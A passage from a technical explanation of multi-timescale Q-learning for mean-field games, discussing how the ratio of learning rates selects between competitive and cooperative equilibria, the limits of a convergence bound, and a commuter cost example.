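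To illustrate how a ratio can select an outcome, An and colleagues constructed a pair of equations with single numbers for μ and Q:

dμ/dt = ρ_μ · (Q − 1)(μ − Q), dQ/dt = −ρ_Q · (μ − ½)(μ − Q + 1).

If μ is slow, Q settles at μ + 1 and μ then goes to 0, so the pair ends at Q = 1 and μ = 0. If Q is slow, μ settles at Q and both end at 1/2. In simulations with steps of 1 and 0.001, the limit depended on which variable was slow and not on the starting point.

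At every ratio, both points are resting points, and the standard test for linear systems shows that both are stable in continuous time. The ratio determines which one attracts typical paths. With the steps in the simulation, small deviations from the other point circle around it without shrinking, so play practically never ends there. The benchmark is different because its competitive conditions have only one solution, which is not the cooperative optimum.

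### When the order does not matter

An and colleagues prove a convergence bound for fixed steps that they intend to cover all ratios. They add a weighted distance between Q and the nearest fixed point to the distance between μ and μ_Q, the distribution that Q would produce in the long run. The sum shrinks by a factor 1 − c at each stage, apart from an error due to the constant steps. The bound is useful only if c is positive. Their formula for c shows that this requires

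K = (response of μ_Q to Q) · (response of Q's target to μ) / (1 − discount factor) < 1,

where each response is the largest change in one variable per unit of change in the other. An appendix to the paper gives the same inequality as a sufficient condition for a unique fixed point. Wherever the bound applies, then, every ratio leads to the neighbourhood of the same point. The bound describes when the ratio is irrelevant and cannot explain why two ratios give different results.

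It does not cover all ratios in practice, either. For c to be positive, ρ_μ must exceed 2K/(1 + K), which is 0.18 for K = 0.1. The population step of 0.0001 in the competitive run meets this condition only if K is below about 0.00005. The bound also assumes that the population's next distribution changes smoothly with Q, which is generally false if players switch abruptly to the action with the lowest cost. *Convergence of Multi-Scale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (2023) uses a smoothed choice of actions instead. According to An and colleagues, that paper proves convergence when the ratio tends to zero or infinity but gives no rate.

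The order can also make no difference when the feedback is strong. If the players in Leslie and Collins's model reversed their speeds, so that strategies always equalled β(Q) while the payoff estimates changed slowly, the resting points would be the same Nash distributions. Near the equilibrium of Shapley's game, the reversed order is stable under the same condition, τ > 1/6. In that game, the helpful difference in speed is the one between the two players.

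In mean-field problems, the competitive and cooperative solutions coincide if a small change in the population does not affect a player's cost at the equilibrium. Suppose commuters dislike standing out from the crowd and have the cost (a − 1)² + (a − m)². Taking m as given, each commuter chooses (1 + m)/2, so a = m = 1 at the equilibrium. A planner, for whom a and m are equal, minimises (a − 1)² and also chooses 1. In the benchmark, the two solutions would coincide if players were drawn to m instead of 1.5m and the term 5m² were absent.
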